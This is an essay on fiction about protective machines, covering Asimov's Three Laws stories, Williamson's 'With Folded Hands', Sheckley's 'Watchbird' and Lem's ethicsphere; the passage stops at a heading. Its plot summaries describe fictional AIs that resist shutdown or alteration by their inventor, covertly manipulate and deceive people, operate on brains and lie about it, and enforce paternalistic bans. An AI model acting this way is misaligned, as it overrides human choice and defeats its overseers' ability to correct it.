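# Harm-proof worlds in fiction: rule-bound machines, boredom and the wish for real stakes

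## The Three Laws and what counts as harm

In a harm-proof world, a machine guarantees that no human suffers lasting death, injury or want. Science fiction has imagined several such worlds since the 1940s, usually by giving a very capable machine a rule about protecting people and having it follow the rule completely. The inhabitants are safe, but they are often bored, play at dying, or long for something they could lose.

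In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), machines called humanoids guard people so closely that they forbid anything dangerous. In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, written in 1994 and published online in 2002, a supercomputer runs the universe and allows injuries because it can undo them. Isaac Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" (1947), collected in *I, Robot* (1950), describes robots so protective that laboratory work around them comes to a stop. The same book ends with "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), where machines that manage the world economy take all of humanity under their protection. In Robert Sheckley's *Watchbird* (1953), flying machines meant to prevent murder end up preventing surgery and ploughing.

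All of these plots depend on what the machine counts as harm, and on whether it is responsible only for the harm it causes or also for the harm it fails to prevent.

### From a ban to a duty

Asimov's answer to that last question is the best known. Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, strands two engineers on Mercury with a malfunctioning robot, and one of them, Powell, counts off the rules that its makers have built into its brain. In order of priority, the Three Laws of Robotics are:

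1. A robot "may not injure a human being", and it may not, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".
2. A robot has to do what people tell it to do, unless that would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, so far as this does not conflict with the First Law or the Second.

The First Law's inaction clause requires a robot to act whenever a person is about to come to harm and the robot could prevent it. Without the clause, a robot could satisfy the law by standing in a cupboard with the power off, but with it, doing so may be a breach. The clause extends the law beyond the robot's own conduct to the dangers around people, and the duty grows with the robot's abilities. A household robot can catch a child who falls off a chair, while a machine in charge of every road, farm and hospital would have to prevent much more harm because it could.

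Because the Three Laws rank obedience below preventing harm, people cannot refuse a robot's protection. A robot has to ignore an order to stand back and let someone take a chance.

Powell adds that each law sets up a "potential" in the robot's brain, and the robot follows the stronger one. The robot on Mercury, nicknamed Speedy, is an expensive model, so its makers have strengthened its Third Law. Powell's partner casually ordered it to fetch selenium from a dangerous spot, which produced only a weak Second Law potential. The two potentials balance at a certain distance from the selenium pool, and Speedy runs in circles there, babbling scraps of Gilbert and Sullivan. Powell breaks the deadlock by walking into danger himself, so that the First Law overrides the other two. Orders and self-protection therefore vary in strength, but for Asimov's later robots even a tiny danger to a human outweighs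 a firm order. Most of the trouble they cause follows from this.

### Harm, risk and a sum about swimming

Philosophers commonly define harm by comparing the life a person has with the one she would have had otherwise. On the counterfactual comparative account, in the standard formulation that Carlson (2018) sets out, an event harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off without it. If a man breaks his wrist on the way to the airport and so misses a plane that crashes, the injury is painful but, on this account, has not harmed him overall.

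It has still harmed him in one respect, since he has a broken wrist. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* makes the same point with a footballer who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal. She may be better off overall for having scored, with bonus pay to come, but the twisted ankle is still what philosophers call a *pro tanto* harm, meaning a harm in one respect. A protective machine that must prevent every such harm has to stop the match, while one that must prevent only overall harm has to find out what the match is worth to her.

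Risk is a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. A swimmer who comes home safe has run a risk but suffered no harm. A machine under the inaction clause cannot wait to see whether the swimmer drowns, because by the time a drowning is certain, it may be too late to prevent. Its duty to prevent harm therefore becomes, in practice, a duty to act on risk. This leaves open how much risk should make the machine act and what that risk should be weighed against.

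Suppose, using invented numbers, that a keen swimmer takes 2,000 hour-long swims in the sea over her life, that each swim carries a one-in-a-million chance of drowning, and that drowning would shorten her life by 40 years.

| | One swim | 2,000 swims |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of drowning | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 0.2% |
| Expected loss of life | about 21 minutes | about 29 days |
| Time enjoyed in the water | 1 hour | about 83 days |

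The expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. Forty years is roughly 14,600 days, and 0.2% of that is 29 days. A rule that weighs both sides compares 29 days with 83 and permits the swims. But she would have spent those 83 days on something else, so a stricter comparison requires each hour in the water to be better than the hour it replaces, by about 35% of the worth of an ordinary hour of her life. A keen swimmer easily meets that standard. Someone who swims only to please a friend might not, so the rule could sensibly lead to different advice for the two of them.

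A rule that counts only harm leaves the bottom row empty. It compares an expected loss of 21 minutes with a loss of zero and forbids the swim. It would still forbid the swim if the risk were one in a billion and the expected loss a little over one second. It would also forbid bicycles, oysters, visits to friends with colds, and stairs whenever there is a ground-floor room to stay in. Because the rule always selects the safest available option, however little else recommends it, anything with the power to enforce it would forbid ordinary life.

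An obvious fix is to let the machine ignore very small risks, such as those below one in a hundred thousand. It would then allow each swim, but the risk over a lifetime of swims is about one in 500, which is above the limit. The machine's decision therefore depends on whether it assesses each swim separately or adds up the risk over the swimmer's lifetime. If it expects to look after her until she dies, it has some reason to add up the risk. Allowing small risks also implies that the activity is worth something, since there would otherwise be no reason to tolerate any risk.

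The comparative definition itself counts against the ban. In about 998 cases out of 1,000, the swimmer would have come home safe every time, so a machine that keeps her on the beach leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been, which is harm by the philosophers' definition. Machines in fiction mostly avoid this difficulty because, at least at first, they take harm to mean only injury and death.

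The wider definition also has a problem. In a stock counterexample, Batman decides against giving Robin a set of golf clubs. Robin is worse off than he would have been with the clubs, yet hardly anyone would say he was harmed. *Harming as making worse off*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, addresses this by counting an event as a harm only if it makes a person as badly off as he is, not if it merely allows him to be. This distinction is attractive for human beings, but the inaction clause removes it for robots by making them responsible for what they allow. Under the clause and the plain comparative definition together, withholding any benefit counts as allowing harm. A robot that could have supplied the golf clubs therefore has to supply them, and a rule that was first about injuries can end up requiring robots to abolish want.

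### Tolerable radiation

"Little Lost Robot" applies the inaction clause to a risk that competent people have already judged worth taking. At Hyper Base, a research station among the asteroids, physicists are developing an interstellar drive. The work sometimes requires a technician to stand briefly in a moderate field of gamma radiation, too weak to affect his body. The project has had two accidents, neither fatal.

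Ordinary robots made this work impossible. Whenever a man stepped into the field, the nearest robot rushed in to drag him out. If the field was very weak, the robot succeeded, and work stopped until someone had cleared all the robots from the area. If the field was a little stronger, the radiation destroyed the robot's brain before it reached him, and the station lost an expensive machine. The staff pointed out that a man could safely stay in the field for half an hour, but the robots replied that he might forget and stay an hour. Strict orders also failed, because the Second Law yields to the First.

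The robots' reply has some merit, because people do forget and an hour in the field might well do damage. But the robots don't estimate how often people forget, or consider that the research might be worth an occasional lapse. In terms of the swimming sum, they count the expected loss from exposure but leave out its benefits.

The government's solution was to have a few robots built with half of the First Law. These robots may not harm a human being, but their law omits the inaction clause, so they can leave a technician standing in a gamma field. The plot begins when an irritated physicist tells one of them to go and lose itself, and it obeys by hiding among sixty-two outwardly identical robots that have the complete law.

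Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist who comes to find it, thinks the modification is reckless, and her argument applies beyond this story. Suppose that a modified robot holds a heavy weight above a man and lets go, knowing that it is fast enough to catch the weight before it lands. Letting go breaks no law, because at that moment the robot expects no injury. Once the weight is falling, gravity is the active force, and the robot can change its mind, do nothing, and let the man die. The modified law permits every step. So the inaction clause also closes a gap in the plain ban on injury, because without it a robot could kill someone by creating a danger that it has no duty to stop.

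To unmask the robot, Calvin and her colleague Bogert first seat a man under a falling weight, which a force beam knocks aside at the last instant. They repeat the drop ten times, and every time all sixty-three robots start forward, the normal ones because the clause compels them and the lost one to imitate them. Bogert remarks that after three or four drops the normal robots must have known the man was safe but could not help themselves. By then they are responding only to the appearance of danger.

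For the next test, Calvin tells the robots that the electric cables between them and the man would kill them. She expects the normal robots to run to their deaths, because human safety outranks their own, and the lost robot to stay seated. All sixty-three stay seated. When she questions them, they explain that a robot that died on the way could not save the man, so both would be lost instead of one. One of the robots suggested this the night before, but they do not know which. This is a comparative argument of the kind Carlson's formula describes, since the man would have been crushed either way and is no worse off because they stayed seated. The robots add that if they survive, they may one day save someone else. The lost robot eventually gives itself away through a difference in training, attacks Calvin, and is killed by a burst of gamma rays.

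Nobody at Hyper Base tries a First Law that weighs a small danger against the value of the work, as the swimming example would suggest. General Kallner, who runs the project, presents only two options, doing without robots or cutting the law in half. A weighing rule would have been harder to build, because someone would have had to tell the robots what the research was worth and how much risk to a technician it could justify.

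### Humanity as the thing to protect

The seated robots' remark about some other person, some other day, anticipates "The Evitable Conflict". They are giving weight to people they have never met as well as to the man in front of them.

In this story, by the mid-twenty-first century, four great computers called the Machines manage the economies of Earth's four regions, and wars have ended. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, has noticed small failures that ought not to occur: overproduction at World Steel, a canal in Mexico two months behind schedule, and falling output at the mercury mines of Almadén. He finds that several of the people responsible belong to the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who resent taking instructions from a computer. He concludes that they are ignoring the Machines' advice in order to discredit them, and he plans to outlaw the group.

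Calvin, now old, tells him that he has it backwards. A Machine treats an executive's habit of disobedience as data and adjusts its advice so that disobeying it still produces the right result. If things have gone wrong for the Society's members, the Machines intended it. The Machines work for everyone at once, she argues, so their First Law must have become "No Machine may harm humanity; or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm". Economic disruption harms humanity more than anything else, and its most likely cause would be the destruction of the Machines, so they must first preserve themselves. They are therefore gently removing the people who threaten them. One man loses his factory but finds another job, and an engineer loses his place on an important project.

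The original wording forbids a robot to injure anyone, with no exception for a good cause. In this argument, the Machines protect humanity as a whole, so they may do a small harm to one person to spare many. Calvin accepts that they do this, though they never harm anyone more than minimally. The order of the duties also changes. Self-preservation, the lowest of the three, becomes the most urgent because the Machines' survival is now a means of keeping the First Law.

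The meaning of harm also widens, from radiation burns to lost output and then to hurt feelings. When Byerley asks the Machines about the errors, they reply only that the matter "admits of no explanation". Calvin thinks they have an explanation but withhold it because people would be unhappy and hurt in their pride to learn that they are no longer in charge. She also suggests that only the Machines know what humanity's ultimate good would be. It might be a farming life with fewer people, complete urbanisation or a caste society, and the Machines would lead people there without telling them.

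Calvin admits that all of this is a guess, and Asimov never shows the inside of a Machine. Just before the story ends, Byerley calls the prospect horrible and she answers that it may be wonderful. Still, her argument holds even if no Machine malfunctions, as long as a protector is powerful enough to affect everyone and nobody has precisely defined "harm".

### What the watchbirds count as killing

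Vagueness is one way a definition can cause trouble. Sheckley's story, published in *Galaxy Science Fiction* in February 1953, gives its machines a quite exact definition. Scientists have found that most murderers give off a distinctive brain wave and glandular scent just before they strike. Seven manufacturers build watchbirds, flying machines that detect these signs and stun the attacker. Some killers lack the signs, and the machines would stop an estimated 70% of murders, so the designers add circuits that let the watchbirds learn and share what they learn.

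Macintyre, an engineer, lists the five conditions built into the circuits. First, the purpose is to stop living organisms from committing murder. Second, murder is an act of violence by one living organism that breaks, mangles, maltreats or otherwise stops the functions of another. Third, most murderers show chemical and electrical signs. Fourth, some do not. Fifth, those murderers can be detected by actions that fit the definition of murder. He calls the arrangement foolproof.

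At first, the watchbirds prevent murders. One knocks down a panicking robber before he can shoot a grocer, and another kills a hired gunman who felt nothing and so gave off no scent. Violent crime falls by half, and then by half again. Then a watchbird stuns a man at work in a slaughterhouse, and another breaks up a prison execution. Others protect a horse from a whip and a deer from a rifle. An old man dies of the shock he receives for stalking a fly with a newspaper. When engineers at one plant switch some watchbirds off, the rest conclude that watchbirds are living organisms too and stop coming in for maintenance. They then treat running cars and radios as alive, and turning one off as murder. They stop a surgeon from making an incision, and his patient dies on the table. Eventually they count the Earth as an organism too, and forbid ploughing.

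Each step follows from the wording, and Sheckley also makes the errors compound. Because the watchbirds count more and more acts as murder, they infer that mild shocks have failed and start giving lethal ones. Meanwhile they are so busy guarding cars and striking down spiders that ordinary homicide rises by 50%.

The watchbirds have no full inaction clause. They must step in when one organism attacks another, but their rules do not cover the fishermen's families who go hungry or the cattle that starve in their pens, because starvation is an act of omission. One of Asimov's robots would have had to feed the hungry, and would also have had to stop many things that a watchbird would allow, such as a lone swim in the sea.

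The comparative definition would have prevented some of the watchbirds' mistakes. Their rule covers any act that looks like breaking something or stopping its functions, whether or not anyone ends up worse off. A surgeon's cut breaks tissue but leaves the patient better off than she would have been without it, so a machine that made the comparison would allow the operation. It would also let someone switch off a radio, which has no life that can go better or worse for it. But it would still protect the steer in the slaughterhouse, which is plainly worse off dead. To exempt the butcher, someone has to decide whose wellbeing matters and how much. Gelsen, the manufacturer with doubts, sees the difficulty when Macintyre proposes adding qualifications. He says they would first have to know what murder is and why, and if they knew that, they would not need the watchbirds.

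Without waiting for an answer, the government orders armoured machines called Hawks, which have learning circuits of their own, to hunt down the watchbirds. By the end of the story, a Hawk has discovered that there are other living organisms to kill.

### Worse off by what measure?

Comparing two lives requires measuring how well each one goes, or what philosophers call wellbeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts the main theories of wellbeing into three families: pleasure, satisfied desire, and a list of objective goods. These theories differ on what counts as harm, and the Machines' silence towards Byerley is a useful example because it causes no physical injury or financial loss.

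Hedonism holds that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain, so harm is anything that leaves a person with a worse balance than she would have had. A ban on swimming harms the swimmer only if nothing equally pleasant fills the time, and the Machines' silence harms nobody, because the truth would have hurt people and ignorance does not. Calvin's own account of their motives is close to this, since it includes a concern not to make people unhappy. The standard doubt is that this measure leaves out things that matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment in which a soul in heaven may choose either eighty years of a rich human life or the mildly pleasant life of a barely conscious oyster, lasting as long as the soul likes. If only the duration and intensity of pleasure matter, the oyster's life is better once it is long enough. Some philosophers accept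 this, but many people would refuse the oyster's life at any length, and they would have the same reason to be wary of a guardian that offered them endless mild contentment.

Desire theories measure a life by how far the person gets what she wants. Harm is the frustration of a desire, and it need not be felt. The swimmer who wants the open sea is worse off in a heated indoor pool even if she enjoys it just as much. Byerley wants to know who is running the world, so the silence harms him even if he never learns there was something to know. The theory's weak point is where desires come from. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but produces a powerful craving every morning, with a free supply guaranteed for life. If wellbeing were simply a total of satisfied desires, the addict's life would be going very well. A protective machine could raise that total in the same way, by giving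 people strong cravings for whatever it could safely provide. Some desire theorists reply that wishes about the shape of one's whole life count for more than daily cravings, and most people wish not to live as addicts.

On an objective list theory, some things are good for a person beyond the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy. The list usually includes friendship and knowledge, and some philosophers add autonomy, which is living by one's own reflection. Harm is the loss of something on the list. By this measure the silence harms everybody, because it keeps the whole population ignorant of the most important fact about their society and deprives them of control over its direction. That includes people who would never complain, such as Madame Szegeczowska, a European official in Asimov's story who finds the quiet life under the Machines pleasant and is glad to leave struggle to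 other regions. A hedonist would see no harm in her case, and a desire theorist probably very little.

Critics call such lists elitist because they tell contented people that their lives are lacking. One compromise is to count the goods on the list only when the person also enjoys or wants them, and Madame Szegeczowska might then lose nothing by her ignorance. Another reply is that a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, one can hold a very demanding view of the good life and also a strict liberal rule against interfering in other people's lives. A person who thinks friendship essential can still leave a hermit in peace. A robot that classed solitude as harm would have to intervene under the First Law's inaction clause, even if the hermit ordered it to go away, because the First Law overrides the Second Law's duty to obey.

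## Machines that forbid danger

The humanoids in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" follow a Prime Directive, "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm", which is written on the name plate each one wears. They mean to apply it to everyone on every planet they can reach, including hermits who want to be left alone.

*Astounding Science Fiction* first printed the story in 1947, five years after it ran Asimov's "Runaround", and Moskowitz later reprinted it in *Doorway Into Time*. Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, reads it as a comment on Asimov. Williamson took Asimov's helpful robots, rather than the hostile ones of older fiction, and looked at them from a different angle. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* finds the same basic points in both sets of rules, although the directive does not mention self-preservation. The directive also needs no separate inaction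 clause, since guarding people already means acting on their behalf, and it leaves out Asimov's ranking. The slogan puts obedience before protection, so a customer might expect the machines to do the same, but the humanoids obey only when protection allows it.

### A free trial

Underhill, the main character, sells androids, a clumsier kind of household robot, in the small town of Two Rivers. One afternoon he comes across a gleaming showroom that was not there the week before. A humanoid greets him by name, offers his family a free trial, and gives him a brochure showing a woman who toils at a stove and then relaxes while a small black machine waits on her. The next day another humanoid is standing in his office with a legal form that would assign his property to the Humanoid Institute in exchange for its service.

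He refuses, but his business fails anyway. One of his salesmen resigns because a humanoid has told him he no longer needs to work. A customer wants her money back. The bank, where the Institute has made a very large deposit, stops lending to him, and soon humanoids work at the bank and assist the judges who handle his bankruptcy. Then they bulldoze his agency. The humanoids take over the town without violence, by offering better service than any human business can, and at first no one notices what they are giving up in return.

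At home, Underhill's wife Aurora has already accepted the trial. The humanoid has cleaned the house, given their daughter a music lesson and done Aurora's hair, and she is delighted. When Underhill orders it to leave, it replies that it cannot unless she asks it to. Later, Aurora asks Underhill in tears whether they can ever get rid of the humanoids, and the one beside him answers that its function is to serve all men forever.

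### What they take away, and on what grounds

The humanoids forbid driving first. Underhill, upset by his visit to the bank, runs a red light, and a humanoid helping the police tells him that driving is too dangerous for human beings. Humanoids will soon drive every car. Harm here means bodily injury, and the ban is easy to defend, because he has just endangered other people and a humanoid driver would take him to the same place. A rule that weighed risks against benefits, as in the swimming example, would often forbid driving too, but unlike the humanoids' rule, it might make an exception on a quiet road for someone who loves driving.

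Next they rebuild his house with sliding doors that only a humanoid can open. He asks for door knobs so he can at least get into the bathroom by himself, and the machine tells him that it is "unnecessary for human beings to open doors". This rule comes from the promise to serve, which the humanoids take to cover every task, and no reading of "harm" supports it. The taps and windows also need a humanoid to work them, but this is because someone might drown himself or jump. Harm now includes what people might do to themselves on purpose, and the precaution applies to everyone.

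In the basement, the darts and exercise clubs have disappeared. When Underhill sarcastically suggests wooden blocks for his son, the humanoids tell him that wood is dangerously hard and has splinters. They will take his own tools too, though he may have equipment for shaping soft plastics instead. The humanoids are still guarding against injury, but now even the smallest injury counts. Soft plastics are also a poor substitute for Underhill, who gave up engineering to run the agency and whistles while he mends a screen door with a hammer and nails.

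The humanoids take away Aurora's stove and kitchen knives, then her needlework. They take her sweets because being even slightly overweight shortens life expectancy. One sweet does no detectable damage, so the ban requires them to count harm as expected years lost, added up over a lifetime. They also take her novels, which are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. Unless they fear that readers will copy the characters, they must be treating distress itself as a harm.

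The children fare no better. Ten-year-old Frank loses his football, boxing gloves and skates, and when he runs away a humanoid brings him back. Gay, who is eleven and hopes to become a great musician, keeps her violin. But her new teacher is a humanoid, and she tells her father she has given up because however hard she tries, she will never be as good as the humanoids. They have not forbidden her to play, and because they do not count her loss as a harm, the directive does not require them to prevent it.

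Sledge, an elderly lodger who lives over the Underhills' garage, has seen the finished version of this world on the planet where the humanoids began. The humanoids there had banned most active sports, and they had banned science because laboratories can create dangers. They rationed alcohol and supervised sex. People could still play cards or walk in the park, with a humanoid watching.

### Unhappiness as an injury

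The directive mentions only harm, but Sledge, who turns out to have invented the humanoids, built them to ensure both safety and happiness. The model in the showroom boasts of having ended human unhappiness on many other planets.

If unhappiness is a harm, Aurora's tears should count against taking away her stove. A machine that weighed a small risk of burns against years of boredom might well give it back. The humanoids never have to weigh the two, because they can treat the boredom separately. They tell Sledge that many people have needed "brain surgery, drugs, and hypnosis" to be happy under the directive. Since the humanoids can make people happy even under bans they hated, they can go on banning things until no danger is left.

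Sledge learns this after a stranger crosses a volcanic wasteland to shoot him. The humanoids overpower the man and hurry him to an operating room. When Sledge next sees him, he has forgotten the attack and whispers that he likes the humanoids because they exist to make men happy. The humanoids may injure one person to prevent a greater injury to another, and that rule might excuse this operation because the man had just fired a gun. It would not cover an operation on someone who is merely miserable, unless they regard misery as an injury and surgery as its cure.

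In the end the humanoids operate on Sledge as well. They tell Underhill that they removed a brain tumour, which had given the old man the delusion that he invented them and disliked the directive. Underhill knows this is a lie. On the way home, his humanoid driver notices him shaking and asks what is wrong. He replies that he is perfectly happy and that it won't have to operate on him. From then on, anyone's claim to be happy is weak evidence, because people who have had the operation believe they are happy and people who fear it will pretend to be.

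A hedonist who thinks the operation works will find it hard to condemn, since Sledge feels better than he has for years. A desire theorist can object that the operation prevented him from getting what he most wanted, but only by counting desires he had before it, because he no longer has any that the humanoids frustrate.

### Why the inventor cannot change the directive

Sledge designed the humanoids on a planet called Wing IV, after a war that his own research had made possible. Politicians and soldiers there wanted unrestricted robots for looting other worlds, so he fled to an empty island continent to finish his work out of their reach. A single brain, the Central, controls all the humanoids, and he built it to defend the directive against interference from any human, including himself.

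After the attempt on his life, he toured Wing IV, saw how people were living, and returned to the Central to alter its relays. He had forbidden the humanoids to touch him or limit his freedom unless he asked, but they ignored this immunity as soon as he threatened the directive, and exiled him by ship. Like Asimov's Machines in "The Evitable Conflict", they treated their own survival as a condition of protecting everyone else, though no rule required them to value it.

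Decades later, Sledge and Underhill assemble a beam weapon in the garage apartment and aim it at Wing IV, 109 light-years away. It fails because the humanoids have copied a shield from the man who came to kill Sledge. They have known about the weapon all along and let him finish it because they want its power source. Sledge collapses, and the humanoid beside him does nothing. It explains that the danger to the directive has passed, so his immunity applies again and it may neither help nor hinder him. It treats him only after he whispers that he gives up his immunity.

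So the humanoids can respect a man's refusal, even when he may die as a result, but Sledge wrote that exception for only one person. If he had written it for everybody, the humanoids would have looked after the people who wanted care, let the others skate and eat sweets, and stepped in only when somebody threatened other people's protection.

### The case for the humanoids

In *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991), Williamson recalls that Americans were proud of technology before the Second World War and Hiroshima, but came to fear the future afterwards. He wrote "With Folded Hands" just after the war because he felt that inventions made with the best intentions might prove disastrous in the long run. He did not oppose technology, and thought people had lost too much of their faith in it. Years later, he also traced the story's emotional force to his infancy on a remote ranch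 in the mountains of northern Mexico, where his frightened mother kept him in a crib for too long and he was frustrated by people he loved and could not hate.

The humanoids protect people from real dangers, as a crib protects a baby. In the war on Wing IV, a beam of a few watts could split the atoms in silver coins, gold fillings or the iodine in a person's thyroid gland. Stronger beams set off ores underground and tore the continents open, and most life on the planet died, even in shelters. In an earlier war, an accident with a new virus had killed the woman Sledge hoped to marry. The humanoids cleared the ruins and seem to have kept their promise to end war, crime and poverty. Even Sledge, who has every reason to find fault with them, never accuses them of breaking it.

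He complains that he found "something worse than war and crime and want and death", namely futility. Some people on Wing IV evidently agreed, since they risked their lives to kill him. But this is a lot to claim for everyone. A woman who would have died at twenty in the next war is better off playing cards at seventy, unless her life is so empty that it is worse than none. Williamson tells the story through a ruined salesman and a guilty inventor, and gives only a line to the employee who was pleased to stop work.

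The humanoids also have grounds to call Sledge dangerous. During his exile he published his discoveries on several planets, hoping to make people strong enough to resist, but the same discoveries had already destroyed Wing IV. His last weapon, which he built over a garage, would have turned Wing IV's seas into a brief nova. It would probably have killed nobody, because the humanoids had moved the population away, but few governments would let a private citizen build such a weapon.

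This defence does not justify most of what the humanoids do. Preventing another such war requires control of weapons and certain laboratories, and preventing road deaths may require control of cars, but neither aim justifies confiscating a novel. A humanoid could reply that sweets also kill people, though more slowly, and it is right if years of life are the only measure. An objector must then argue that a woman may choose to shorten her own life by eating sweets, even though she may not shorten other people's lives.

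### A sequel that readers could not agree about

Williamson returned to the subject in *The Humanoids* (1949), a novel set about ninety years later on another planet. Its hero, the weapons physicist Clay Forester, joins a group of rebels with psychic powers. When his wife Ruth complains of boredom, the humanoids give her euphoride, a drug that wipes out much of her mind and leaves her contented. The rebels lose, and the humanoids alter Forester's mind too. He wakes thirty years later with no wish to resist them and is enthusiastic about their plans. By then Ruth has recovered her mind and left him for a man who willingly helped the humanoids.

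Kirkus Reviews found *The Humanoids* more hopeful than the "chilling" original story. Williamson told McCaffery that he had meant the ending as a tragedy, seen through the eyes of people brainwashed into thinking they were happy. He had read reviews from perhaps fifty newspapers, and no two reviewers interpreted it the same way. He called the ending ambiguous and unsatisfactory. It is easy to see why reviewers disagreed, since the final pages show a flourishing civilisation and a cheerful hero, and a reader can call that tragic only by giving more weight to what Forester wanted earlier than to what he feels now.

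### Clothes that stop a slap

In *Observation on the Spot* (1982), the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem imagined a world that protects people without guards. The traveller Ijon Tichy visits a planet of intelligent birds, where a country called Luzania has filled its surroundings with microscopic machines. Lem calls the machines *bystry*, from a Polish word for quick-witted, and the environment they create the ethicsphere. *Betryzacja i etykosfera* (Kobiela, 2022) explains that the ethicsphere is meant to work in ethics as nature works in physics. It makes landing a blow on a neighbour impossible, just as physics makes walking through a wall impossible, so nobody forbids it.

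The *bystry* recognise an intended attack by bodily signals and then stop it. The attacker releases adrenaline, his muscles tense slightly and the electric charge of his skin changes, while the likely victim shows signs of fear. The head of the institute in charge invites Tichy to test the system by slapping his face. Tichy swings, and his jacket sleeve goes rigid. It softens when he gives up the idea of hitting anyone. He takes off the jacket, notices his shirt starting to react, takes that off too, and tries again bare-chested. His feet shoot apart as if the floor were oiled ice, and he falls flat.

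This is a better test than the one used by Sheckley's watchbirds, which went by what an act looked like. A willing sparring partner feels no terror, and Lem suggested that the *bystry* could learn to tell sport and sex from assault. But the test doesn't cover cruel remarks or broken promises, and Kobiela argues that the ethicsphere is really a safety system with a moral name. Besides stopping attacks, it cushions collisions, breaks down poisons and prevents disease, so it also protects people from accidents and from themselves.

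The Luzanians try to escape the ethicsphere. Undressing does not help, because the *bystry* are everywhere outside the body, including in the air. Some people travel to Kurdlandia, a hostile neighbouring state without *bystry*, to spend time in natural surroundings. Others kidnap Tichy and try to kill him, because he comes from another planet and the system has never handled anything like him. Lem's Luzanians feel shut in, and a computer that imitates Bertrand Russell describes the ethicsphere as a vast number of invisible straitjackets. Kucharczyk, a critic whom Kobiela cites, thinks that repeatedly trying and failing to hurt someone would itself cause frustration.

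Another speaker in the novel asks whether it is not better that nobody can turn anybody else into a lampshade. The speaker admits that preventing cruelty will make some people unhappy, but says they will just have to be unhappy. Lem, who had hidden from the Germans in occupied Lwów because of his Jewish origins, took this argument seriously. A philosopher on the planet has a theory that the world is biased against life, because killing is easier than reviving and tormenting people is easier than making them happy. The ethicsphere is an attempt to reverse that bias. Lem disliked goodness that came from outside a person instead of from the person's own principles, but he said that nobody could decide in the abstract whether the bargain was worth making.

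Kobiela thinks the charge of imprisonment is exaggerated, because the ethicsphere only stops harmful acts from succeeding and leaves people free to attempt them. This is a good defense of blocking the slap, since nobody had a right to land it, but a weaker one when someone wants to do a thing dangerous only to herself and the ethicsphere removes the danger.

### Removing the wish instead

In Lem's earlier novel *Return from the Stars* (1961), people change themselves. The astronaut Hal Bregg comes home from a voyage that lasted ten years for him and 127 years on Earth. While he was away, Earth introduced betrization, a compulsory treatment that acts on the developing brain in early life. It reduces aggressive drives by 80 to 88% and willingness to take personal risks by 87% on average. Treated people remain as intelligent as before, and no law has to stop them from killing because the idea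 does not occur to them.

The ethicsphere prevents people from fulfilling some of their wishes but does not change what they wish for. Betrization removes the wishes themselves, without changing the surroundings. Williamson's humanoids first change people's surroundings, then alter the brains of those who remain unhappy. Kobiela reports that critics usually consider the ethicsphere the lesser evil because it does not alter the person, although Kucharczyk disagrees.

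Bregg finds a peaceful society that lacks intellectual passion and deep feeling and no longer sends out dangerous expeditions. He regards the treatment as a mutilation. Kobiela doubts that the novel justifies this verdict. Lem assumes that aggression and the taste for risk disappear together. Most of the benefits he shows come from ending aggression, and most of the losses come from ending the taste for risk, so a treatment that removed only aggression might escape much of the criticism. Lem's future Earth has also changed in other ways, such as gaining control of gravity, so the dullness may have causes besides the treatment.

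### Liberty, activity and danger

When Sledge explains why he tried to alter the directive, he mentions people's freedom to choose, to work and play, and to risk their lives, all in one sentence. These freedoms are separate, and in the stories people sometimes lose one and keep another.

| Case | Liberty | Useful or absorbing activity | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora's sweets | Lost | Not affected | A slight, long-term risk removed |
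| Aurora's cooking | Lost | Lost | Removed |
| Gay's violin | Kept | Lost | None to begin with |
| A mountain climb in the ethicsphere | Mostly kept | Kept | Removed |
| Space exploration after betrization | No ban, but no wish to go | Lost | Removed |

Consent affects each of these losses differently. Nobody in Two Rivers really consents. Aurora agrees to a trial without knowing what will follow, and Underhill yields only when he has no alternative. But suppose the humanoids had published an honest brochure that disclosed the brain surgery, and every adult had thought it over and signed.

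Most of the complaint about liberty would then disappear, provided that people could change their minds. A woman who asks a friend to hide the biscuits has not lost her freedom if she can ask for them back. If she cannot, her earlier decision binds her even if she regrets it, which is roughly Aurora's position when she breaks down in tears. Children are a harder case, because Frank and Gay never sign anything and betrization works on people too young to agree to it. The Luzanians can at least visit Kurdlandia, although leaving home is a lot to ask of anyone who refuses. Sledge's immunity, extended to everyone, would be a much better safeguard. The Death Contract in Roger Williams's novel, under which a machine holds back its rescue until the moment of death, is a limited version of the same right.

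The loss of useful activity would remain even for someone who knowingly accepted it in exchange for an end to war or housework. She would have no grievance against the machines, but she would be just as bored. Even a right to withdraw would help only in part. Aurora could have her stove back, but Underhill could not revive his agency, because his customers prefer humanoids. Gay could send her teacher away, but she would still know how well it played.

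Whether removing danger is a further loss depends on why people wanted the danger. Lem expected climbers to lose interest in mountains that could not hurt them. A climber who had agreed to the ethicsphere could blame no one for this, but she would still have lost something she cared about and would have to go to Kurdlandia to find it. But if she valued only a hard route and the chance of failing on it, the ethicsphere could leave her both and catch her when she fell.

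## A machine that allows injury and undoes it

In Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a supercomputer called Prime Intellect runs everything in existence. It has ended death, illness and want for fourteen trillion people, and it lets them do almost anything to themselves. Lem's ethicsphere would catch a falling climber before she hit the ground, whereas Prime Intellect would let her hit it if she had asked to, and then restore her body.

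Williams, a programmer from New Orleans, outlined the story in 1982 as a student but could not think of an ending. In 1994 an unusually vivid dream gave him the first chapter, and he finished the book about a year later, after roughly fourteen days of writing. Kuro5hin, a website he wrote for, first published it in 2002, free online. By the following April, Williams estimated that between 5,000 and 10,000 people had read it, and a tip jar had brought in $750. Donner reviewed it in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in 2004 and found it well written and very creative, though flawed. He ranked it among the more important works of fiction about a technological singularity, the point at which a machine more intelligent than people transforms the world. The novel contains extreme violence and sexual content, some of it in the first few pages.

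### A shooting in a television studio

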